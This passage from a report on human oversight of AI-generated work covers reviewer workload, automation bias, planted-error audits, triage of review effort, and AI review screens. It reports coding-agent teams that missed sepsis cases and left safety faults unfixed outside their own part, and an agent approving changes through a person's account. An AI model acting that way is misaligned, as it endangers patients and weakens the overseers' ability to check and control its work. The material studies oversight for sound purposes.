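People may also have examined more changes than the data show, because a maintainer who reads a change carefully and accepts it without comment leaves no record of a review. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. About 69% of human-written changes also had no visible human reviewer, so a firm that finds nominal reviews shouldn't assume AI caused them. If it still has the records, it should check how often people examined work before it adopted AI.

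### Why a sensible reviewer checks less when busy

The queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo gives a reason to expect less checking as output grows, even if every reviewer is conscientious. In an extension of the model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from an escaped error).

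Each review takes up the reviewer's time and delays everything else in the queue, and that delay grows as the team gets busier. Review effectiveness is the rate at which checking reduces the remaining risk.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, effectiveness and loss are both 2. Reviewer time initially costs 0.426 per hour, so the threshold is 0.426 ÷ (2 × 2), or about 11%. When risky drafts become more common, the added load raises the cost to 1.316 and the threshold to about 33%. Review of a draft with a 20% chance of an error drops from 19 minutes to none. For a draft with a 50% chance of an error, review drops from 46 minutes to 13, and the chance that an error remains afterwards rises from 11% to 33%.

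A draft with a given chance of an error gets less scrutiny when risky drafts are more common. Each reviewer is behaving sensibly, since a longer review would delay other work. Telling reviewers to be more careful wouldn't change that trade-off, but a manager could change it by reducing the load or by making a missed error count for more in the reviewer's own assessment.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculated these responses and didn't observe them in a real team. In a related experiment, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a diagram-making AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. If the reverse also holds, people will rely more on AI as its errors become rarer.

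Reviewing less carefully can be a reasonable response to a better model. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 3% of drafts go out with an error. If a better model reduces the error rate to 2%, fewer drafts go out with an error even if reviewers catch none. A firm might well prefer this, but it should then stop describing the approvals as human decisions.

### Experiments in which people accepted wrong AI output

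Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest estimate of its size comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

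When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the AI system and chosen its error rate, so these percentages don't predict how often radiologists would accept a wrong suggestion from a real product.

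Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given a version without them.

Both experiments show that people follow bad advice, but not at what point their checking fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this by watching 36 people work with a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's program contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. One program, meant to total a customer's charges, ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because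 the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%), although they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65. They examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 attempts and produced evidence of the error in 35. In five of those 35, the participant didn't realise what the evidence on the screen meant.

In 79% of the attempts in which people missed an error, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

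The tasks were small programming exercises, and one participant saw little reason to try hard because they felt low-stakes. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% applies to this set of errors, not to human review in general.

Reviewers may not treat a complicated AI-written change as carefully as they intend to. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it. Only 19.4% said so about a human-written change. The paper also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

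Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians had usually been present at the conversation, so they knew what the note should contain. The review adds that missing information is particularly hard to notice.

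### Fatigue from supervising AI

Reviewers may also check less because they are tired. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced the mental fatigue that the researchers call "brain fry". Those who used several AI tools or supervised several agents were most at risk.

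The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* adds that people with this kind of fatigue reported 39% more major errors. The survey can't show that supervising AI caused either the fatigue or the errors. People who oversee several agents may have harder jobs to begin with, and exhausted people may remember more of their mistakes.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that AI can add to a reader's effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased developers' mental workload, regardless of program size or the developers' experience. The paper's explanation is that the reader still has to understand the code and also has to compare it with what the AI says about it. An AI summary attached to each document might likewise make reviewing more tiring for a careful reviewer, even if it saves a careless one time.

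*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire. If a reviewer sends back 8% of documents before lunch and 2% at the end of the day, and the documents arrive in no particular order, the later documents are probably getting less scrutiny. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks before their scrutiny drops.

### Start with time, refusals and reasons

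A team can start testing its reviews by logging how long the reviewer had each item open and whether they approved, changed or refused it. It may already have this data. The supplier plan takes 42 minutes to read at ordinary speed, so a reviewer who approves it after four minutes hasn't read most of it.

A long review time proves much less, because a document can stay open during lunch. Time is still somewhat informative. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Counting keystrokes would have been misleading, because people spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the error and 43% when they missed it. Heart rate and eye movements didn't reliably separate good reviews from bad ones either, so there is little reason to monitor staff that way.

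The refusal rate helps show whether reviewers can say no, but the team should also record what happens to the items they refuse. If somebody more senior regularly approves those items unchanged, the reviewers are only giving advice.

A low refusal rate may mean that the drafts are good. If a reviewer approves all of 100 documents, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and perhaps only 3% of the drafts deserve refusal. A high refusal rate can also mislead. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted for them. They were clearly free to ignore the drafts, but the system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so an unused draft doesn't mean that someone read it and rejected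 it.

The team should also ask reviewers to explain each approval in a sentence or two, naming something they checked. Ana and Chloe could both have written "Looks fine" about the supplier plan, so that note wouldn't show how their reviews differed. A note such as "I compared the three largest prices with the suppliers' quotes" describes a check that somebody else could repeat. For important decisions, reviewers could add what would have made them refuse. Ben would have had to write that nothing could, because the department had already signed the contract.

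If reviewers spend one minute writing reasons for each document, 500 documents a month would take them more than eight hours, so the team may want to ask for reasons on only a random sample. Reviewers can also copy old reasons or have AI write new ones, so a colleague could occasionally ask a reviewer, a day later, what the document recommended and why that seemed right.

It may also be worth asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked. In the coding experiment, people rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they had caught the error and 3.49 when they had missed it. Their confidence was almost the same in both cases. The thoroughness ratings are useful for comparing one person's reviews with each other, but they don't show which of two people is more careful, since some people give themselves high marks for everything.

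### Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch

None of these records shows how many errors reviewers miss. A team can estimate that by putting known errors into some of the documents and seeing which ones reviewers catch. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, suggests that employers introduce random errors to audit performance and reward workers for vigilance.

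The errors should resemble those that AI makes in the team's own work. Altered numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed conclusions, which *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used for research papers, also suit office documents. The test should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

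| Kind of error | Example in the supplier plan |
|---|---|
| Altered number | The summary promises savings of $250,000, but the table adds up to $205,000 |
| Exaggerated claim | A supplier that delivers on time nine times in ten "always" delivers on time |
| Reversed conclusion | The text recommends the supplier with the longest delays as the fastest |
| Omission | The plan leaves out the fee for cancelling the current contract |

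Someone outside the review team should choose the documents at random, keep a list of the errors, and correct them all before anyone acts on the documents. If a missed error could hurt someone, as in medicine or benefits, the team should use copies of closed cases instead of live ones.

Suppose a team reviews 500 documents a month and plants an error in ten of them. After five months, its reviewers have caught 35 of 50, or 70%. Because 50 is a small number, the true catch rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

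(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%. The team can be fairly sure that its reviewers catch more than half of such errors. It can't tell whether they miss a fifth of them or more than two-fifths.

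The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors escape. Suppose reviewers found 140 real errors in the same five months. If they catch 70%, there were about 200 in total and 60 got through. At the ends of the interval, about 33 or 110 would have got through. This estimate works only if real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Going by the coding experiment, a team would expect to catch 75% of planted errors if they were all like those in the easiest task, but 8% if they were all like those in the hardest.

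A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the team should also count how often reviewers reject sound documents. Litvak's test did not measure this.

### Compare busy weeks with quiet ones

To find out whether reviewers check less when they are busy, the team can split its results by the size of the backlog. Busy weeks may also bring harder documents, so the team should plant the same mix of errors in busy and quiet weeks. It should also compare review times, refusal rates and written reasons, which accumulate much faster than planted errors.

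If the 35 catches were 20 out of 25 in quiet weeks and 15 out of 25 in busy ones, the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 45 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the team would need about 80 planted errors in each kind of week, which would take 16 months at ten a month. The 25 it already has in each would be enough to show a fall to 40%. A small team can therefore detect a sharp fall in busy weeks but will probably miss a moderate one.

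If review times fall by half in busy weeks and refusals fall too, the team doesn't have to wait 16 months to act. It could give reviewers fewer documents for a few weeks and see whether both return to their usual levels.

### How planted errors can mislead and do harm

People behave differently once they know about a test. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but a firm that announces the results of one test before running the next could overestimate how well its reviewers check work in an ordinary week.

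The extra care may not last either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but just 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a firm would learn more from planting a few errors every week than from running a large test once a year.

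Planting too many errors causes other problems. The participants in the diagram experiment used AI less after seeing it fail more often, and reviewers who keep finding planted errors may also start to distrust a tool that rarely makes real ones. If the true error rate is 1%, planting ten errors in 500 documents roughly triples the rate reviewers could see. Reviewers might also assume that a real error is another test and not warn the author. The team should tell reviewers soon after each planted error that it was planted.

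Staff who discover a secret test may reasonably feel that their employer has tried to trap them. A firm can reduce this risk by announcing beforehand that it will plant errors, without saying where, and by reporting results for the team rather than for individuals. It should also decide in advance how it will respond to a poor result. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in quiet weeks and 40% in busy ones, the workload is probably the cause, and disciplining the people who missed errors would lead everyone else to hide their own mistakes.

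Planted errors also can't test every part of a decision. The supplier plan could have correct prices, fair claims and nothing missing, and still be a bad idea because the current supplier is the only one that will deliver at short notice. To find out whether anyone considered this, the firm would have to ask the eight people who approved the plan what they thought would happen if the department kept its current supplier.

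## Reduce what reaches human reviewers

If a firm's reviewers catch fewer errors in busy weeks, it can usually help them sooner by sending them less to review than by hiring more, because new reviewers may need months to learn the material. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers at a large software company cope with AI-written code. It drew on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590, who typically spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Developers said it helped most when the organisation supported reviewing more and when code authors and their tools took over some of the reviewers' work. Those who used AI to review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part, so the ranking of what helped is a rough guide.

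The first thing to settle is whether anyone needs the document, since nobody has to check, shorten or sort a document that doesn't exist.

### Ask whether anyone needs the document

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that authors can use AI to build a quick version instead of describing the idea. The reviewer may then hear about a bad idea only after the whole change is finished.

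Asking before generating a document takes little time. Before generating the supplier plan, the colleague could have asked two people whether a change of supplier was worth considering and who would decide. If each spent five minutes answering, that would take ten minutes, compared with the combined 336 minutes the plan takes its eight readers. Asking saves readers' time overall if it prevents more than about one such plan in 34.

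Managers can undermine this by rewarding AI use for its own sake. In 2025, the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would evaluate employees on their AI use. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* that Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, has since admitted to getting carried away.

Asking first can also delay good ideas, because a working version often shows more than a description. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed has a team that reviews design and code together to save time. A firm can let people try anything, as long as they ask before sending it to reviewers. If nobody has turned down a request for two months, asking has probably become a formality. If there are fewer documents but more long chat messages, people have only moved the reading to chat.

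### Make the author answer for the document

An author who does send a document should state its purpose, check the facts, write a short version and attach the evidence. For the supplier plan, a 35-word note would cover most of this: "Please decide by Friday whether to replace our packaging supplier. I recommend doing so, which would save $205,000. I checked the three largest prices against the attached quotes. I have not checked the delivery times." Readers can finish it in about ten seconds, and they can see from the last sentence that the delivery times still need checking.

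Many software reviewers already put off or skip work that arrives without something like this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 64.9% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if its description was vague or generic. 51.0% said the same of very large changes that the author had not divided into parts. Only 8.4% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such faults. A written rule would make these private habits visible to authors and protect a junior reviewer who wants to return a manager's document unread.

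The survey also asked respondents which two things an author could supply to make a review most efficient. The table shows how often they chose each one (Rahman et al., *Plausible Is Not Enough*).

| Supplied with the change | If a person wrote it | If AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Small example or test that shows the problem | 45.2% | 37.7% |
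| Smaller changes in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Author's statement that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Name of the person who will maintain it | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Purpose comes first in both cases. For AI-written changes, respondents were twice as likely to want the author to accept responsibility explicitly, but no more likely to want a name. They may also value a statement of purpose less because AI can write a fluent one. In July 2026, the software engineer Kenton Varda banned AI-written descriptions of changes from his team's work. He said the descriptions repeated details that reviewers could see in the code and left out "the higher-level framing" that reviewers needed (quoted in Willison, 2026).

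Evidence saves time only if the reviewer believes it. When a person had written the change, 41.0% of respondents said that tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them. For AI-written changes, this fell to 23.8%, and 55.2% relied instead on reasoning through the critical cases themselves. One respondent trusted only the code and no AI-generated evidence. An author should therefore attach evidence that exists independently of the AI system, such as a supplier's quote for a price or the signed contract for a cancellation fee. Of the 171 respondents who proposed a rule for their team, a third wanted evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a plan for reversing a change to a database.

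These duties may only move the work from reviewers to authors. One respondent complained of AI-written code that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour", but it is also wasteful for an author to spend more time than the reviewers save. If a note takes the author 30 minutes and saves eight readers 15 minutes each, the team gains 90 minutes. If the note has only one reader, the team loses 15 minutes. The note can still be worthwhile if that reader is a senior lawyer whose queue delays everyone else, or if the author finds an error that the lawyer would have missed. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review of their code and correct the code before submitting it, which may take them less time than checking it without AI.

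Authors can also have AI write the note, so a reviewer should occasionally ask the author about it, such as why they checked only three prices. If authors often can't answer, or reviewers send back as many documents as before, the duties have become a formality.

### Limit size and work in progress

Large AI-written changes are hard to review even with a good note. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 55% found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over many files. When AI had written much of a change, 57% paid more attention to whether the change was needlessly large or complex. 69% agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with the code agents produce.

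Size limits help mainly by letting reviewers stop early. Splitting a twenty-page plan into four parts doesn't reduce the total reading, but a reviewer who rejects the first part may save the author from writing the other three. However, each part may look sensible on its own, and nobody may notice that the parts don't fit together. This has probably happened if the number of documents rises, the total number of pages doesn't fall, and nobody can say who read all the parts.

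A limit on work in progress caps how many items an author can have waiting for review. An author who reaches it must withdraw an item, or wait until reviewers finish one, before submitting another. Some respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues proposed such a cap for AI-written changes, but the survey can't show how well one works. The arithmetic behind it is simple. In a steady queue,

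average wait = number of items waiting ÷ number of items finished per week.

Suppose 150 documents are waiting for review and reviewers finish 50 a week. The average wait is three weeks. A cap of 50 on the review queue reduces that wait to one week, but reviewers still finish only 50 a week, and the other 100 documents now wait on their authors' computers. The cap saves time only if authors respond by writing less, dropping weak documents or helping with reviews.

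A cap can also block useful output. If authors can write 80 documents a week and reviewers can finish 50, then 30 will go unreviewed with or without a cap, but the cap affects which ones. It could keep out an excellent proposal because its author already has two mediocre ones in the queue, so authors should be free to swap a waiting document for a better one. Someone other than the author should grant exemptions for urgent items. If reviewers have free time while authors are holding finished work, the cap is too low.

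### Sort by the harm an error would do

The work that still reaches reviewers should get more or less scrutiny depending on its risk. Software reviewers already treat some changes as safer than others. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept an AI-written change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For simple tidying of code, 73.6% said this was likely or very likely, compared with 5.4% for code that affects security.

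Acceptance of human-written and AI-written changes differed most for restructured code that was supposed to work exactly as before. For this kind of change, 52.3% would accept a person's work without more explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. A department should be similarly careful with a "minor rewording" of a contract, because the reviewer has to read it to find out whether it is minor.

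Software could help reviewers find the risky parts of a document. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool that marks the risk of each file and line. They received 97 responses to a follow-up survey and discarded 54 as AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. These practitioners had seen only an animated demonstration, so the survey doesn't show that the tool would do so.

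The evidence for sorting is better when the aim is to find the best submissions. In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, Kireyev, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) used records from a platform where experts had rated 74,436 ideas for advertisers in 153 contests. They built a model that combined AI ratings with the experts' ratings and learned from the sponsors' past choices how much weight to give each. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with this model, the platform could have found every finalist by reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than under the usual method of starting with the highest average expert scores.

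Kireyev and colleagues attribute only 3.8% of the reduction directly to the AI ratings and the rest to better weighting of the experts' scores. A firm could therefore gain a good deal just by checking which experts' past judgements turned out to be right. With the AI ratings, the model could make five of ten experts redundant, compared with three without them. But the experts whom AI could imitate most easily weren't necessarily the worst, so a firm that dismissed them might lose good judges.

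The result comes from past contests whose finalists were already known. In a new contest, nobody can tell when they have found the last finalist. Overlooking one good idea among hundreds also does a contest little harm, whereas a benefits office that overlooks a wrongly rejected claim can leave someone without income. An organisation that wants to prevent harm should sort documents by how much harm an error would do, even if this means reading many sound ones.

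If AI does the sorting, it may be best to hide its reasons from reviewers. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which AI recommended which ideas to reject. The recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a written justification. Evaluators who saw one examined the ideas less and were less likely to overrule a bad recommendation.

### Work out what goes unread

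Suppose a department has 40 hours of reviewer time a week and receives 200 items. One item in ten contains an error, and a full review catches 70% of errors. The table shows one way to divide the time among three classes of risk.

| If the item is wrong | Items | Time per full review | Rework per missed error | Reviewed | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very costly or irreversible | 20 | 60 minutes | 40 hours | 20 | 0 |
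| Moderately costly | 60 | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 36 | 24 |
| Cheap to correct | 120 | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 12 | 108 |

Reviewing everything would take 70 hours. If reviewers take items as they arrive, they get through about 114 a week and leave unread about nine of the 20 items whose errors would cause the most rework. The remaining errors require an average of 91 hours of rework a week. If reviewers follow the division in the table, they read only 68 items, but rework falls to about 70 hours. Giving every item 12 minutes would leave those 20 items with a fifth of the review time they need.

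The department leaves 132 items unread, and about 13 of them contain errors. It should record all 132 as unread. Errors in the 24 unread items of moderate risk cause about 24 hours of rework a week. If the department can't accept those errors, it needs another 12 hours of reviewers' time or fewer items.

An hour of review saves 2.8 hours when spent on the items likely to cause the most rework, 1.4 hours on the moderate ones, and only about 25 minutes on those likely to cause the least. Reviewing everything in the last group would waste time, but the department still checks 12 of these items a week, chosen at random, to find out whether they are as harmless as it thinks. Over ten weeks, reviewers should find about eight errors in 120 items. If they find 17, the error rate may have doubled.

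Samples reveal common faults much more easily than rare ones. Von Ahn said that if AI wrote 1,000 stories for Duolingo's learners, 20% might be "pure slop". Someone who read 20 of them at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad story. If only 1% were bad, the chance would be 18%. A department therefore can't use samples to guard against errors that are rare but disastrous.

The division also depends on putting items in the right class. If six of the 120 items in the bottom class belonged in the top class, they would add about 22 hours of rework a week. Authors want quick approval, so they shouldn't choose the class. The department can set rules instead, for example that an item gets a full review if it commits more than a certain sum, affects someone's income or can't be undone. It should revise the rules if an item from the bottom class causes serious harm, or if that class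 keeps growing although the work hasn't changed.

### Name who decides

When several people each check part of a document, each may assume that someone else is judging the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in teams of AI agents. Its experiments involved no people, so an office could try the same methods but can't assume they would work there.

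In one task, a manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could achieve both goals, so the agents had to decide how to balance them.

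Programs built by teams of agents usually caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent with the same AI model. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, and between 1 and 36 points with the others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's owner therefore can't assume a better model will close the gap.

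Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they did notice that it was missing patients, they were also less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in people who witness an emergency with others. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

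Some obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat, and telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points, and the combination was the most reliable remedy overall. It still left an 8-point gap for one model in the news task.

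An office could try the same with the supplier plan by giving one person the authority to approve or reject it. Suppose that person reads the whole plan in 42 minutes, two specialists spend ten minutes each on the parts they know, and the other five people read a two-minute summary. Total reading time would fall from 336 minutes to 72, and everyone would know whom to warn about a problem.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as one of the main reasons they would stop reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share who said so for a human-written change. A name in the records isn't enough to make ownership clear, because a coding agent can act through a person's account, as Manji found at the startup where some approvals came only from an agent.

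A manager can check whether the arrangement works by asking three people to name the person who decided about a recent document. If they give different names, nobody was clearly in charge. If they all name the same person, who never opened the document, that person probably has too much to decide. The 20 most costly items in the example need 20 hours of review a week, which is too much for someone with another job. The department could divide them by subject among several people, as long as each item has one person who can refuse it and a deputy for when that person is away.

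## Use AI and formal proof to check AI output

The department in the last example leaves 132 items a week unread because its reviewers have no time for them. An AI system could read them all in minutes, and many software teams already use AI to review code. Scalable oversight is a problem of time as well as skill. Researchers often focus on skill. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than people. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about work at OpenAI, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. If output grows tenfold and reviewers' hours stay the same, people can spend only a tenth as long on each item. A method is therefore scalable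 only if the human time it needs grows more slowly than output.

### How much an AI screen saves

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI-assisted documents a month and 2% of them, or 200, contain a fault. An AI screen reads them all, catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound documents. People then have to check

180 faulty documents + 490 sound ones = 670 documents,

and 20 faults pass. At ten minutes each, the checking takes about 112 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for reading everything.

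This is a large saving, but human checking still grows as fast as output. At ten times the volume, people check 6,700 documents and 200 faulty ones get past the screen. Fewer false alarms would help, but even a screen with none would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 faulty documents, nearly three times the original 670. Human hours would stay level only if the AI that writes the documents made fewer mistakes, or if flagged mistakes were corrected without a person.

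These figures also assume that people recognise every fault the screen flags. If they recognise only 70%, they overlook 54 of the 180 flagged, and 74 faults pass instead of 20.

It takes a lot of work to find out what the screen misses. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged documents are faulty, or one in 467. For a 95% chance of finding even one of them in a random sample, the organisation would have to check about

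ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 20 ÷ 9,330) ≈ 1,400 documents,

twice as many as the screen flagged. (The formula allows the same document to come up twice. Without repeats, about 1,300 are enough.) At least this sample hardly grows with volume. With 100,000 documents and the same screen, about 1,400 would still be enough.

Most of the flags in the example are false alarms, since only 27% of the flagged documents are faulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in an article with the same title as the talk, give a formula for whether a flag is worth raising:

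value of a flag = chance it is right × cost avoided − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct flag avoids an hour of rework, checking any flag takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The average flag then saves about 2.5 minutes. If the rework takes less than 51 minutes, the organisation loses time by checking the flags. Flags save less time when authors make fewer errors, because a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only 0.5% of the documents were faulty, just 8% of the flags would be right.

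People stop using a slow or noisy tool, so OpenAI trained its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though this meant missing some problems. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code.

A real screen may catch far fewer than 90% of faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, gave three of Anthropic's models 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, accepted 67% at low effort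 and 45% at high effort. Overall, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

A screen that missed 45% of faults and flagged 9% of sound documents would leave people with nearly 1,000 documents to check, and 90 faults would still pass. But the AI was tested on unusually hard cases, because ordinary tests had already removed the more obvious faults. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. These results are most relevant to teams that already test their code well and want AI to find what the tests miss. Such a review costs under nine cents with Opus 5.5.

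### When author and reviewer share the same errors

An organisation might add a second AI screen to catch the 20 of 200 faults that the first one misses. If the two made mistakes independently, the second would miss only 10% of those 20, or two faults. People would have about 1,150 documents to check instead of 670, because each screen would raise its own false alarms. But if the second screen missed the same faults as the first, all 20 would still get through.

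*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) predicts something similar when an AI system reviews code written by a related system and has only the code to go on. The reviewer can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. A written specification gives the reviewer something else to check the code against. For the supplier plan, the suppliers' quotes and the current contract would serve the same purpose.

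Most AI reviews of AI-written code on GitHub come from the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. People may also have reviewed many of these changes, but the data don't show whether they did.

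Using a reviewer from another company may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and others. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. OpenAI's evidence on using a model to review its own code is more encouraging. The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in code from the same underlying model, but authors acted on its comments almost as often in both cases (53% for human-written changes and 46% for the agent's).

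Summaries can fail in the same way. Besides the model of readers' attention described earlier, Kuhle models an AI summary that reports the majority answer from a large number of papers. Careful papers are right with probability *q*, independently of one another, and a share *s* of all papers repeats the answer of a single AI system. When that system is wrong, a share *q*(1 − *s*) of the papers is right. They form a majority only if

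*s* < 1 − 1 ÷ (2*q*).

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary starts to repeat the AI's mistakes once more than 37.5% of the papers contain them. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, this threshold falls to about 17%. A manager who asks for a summary of forty reports can run into the same problem. Thirty of the reports may agree because the colleagues who wrote them asked the same AI system.

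### What happens when reviewers get AI help

Errors aside, an AI reviewer saves people time only if it doesn't attract more work. In February 2025, GitHub released Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests before a person decides whether to accept them. In the natural experiment mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not.

At any given moment, human-written changes with a Copilot review were about 4% more likely to be merged than those without one, so they moved slightly faster. For changes from automated accounts, the chance was 21% lower with a review. The speed advantage shrank as changes got larger.

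The maintainers still had more work. They reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each had about 14% more review comments, which makes roughly a quarter more comments in total. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors submit more when they can count on instant feedback. Human-written changes also had 14% fewer added lines, so the extra pull requests may have been easier to review than the earlier ones.

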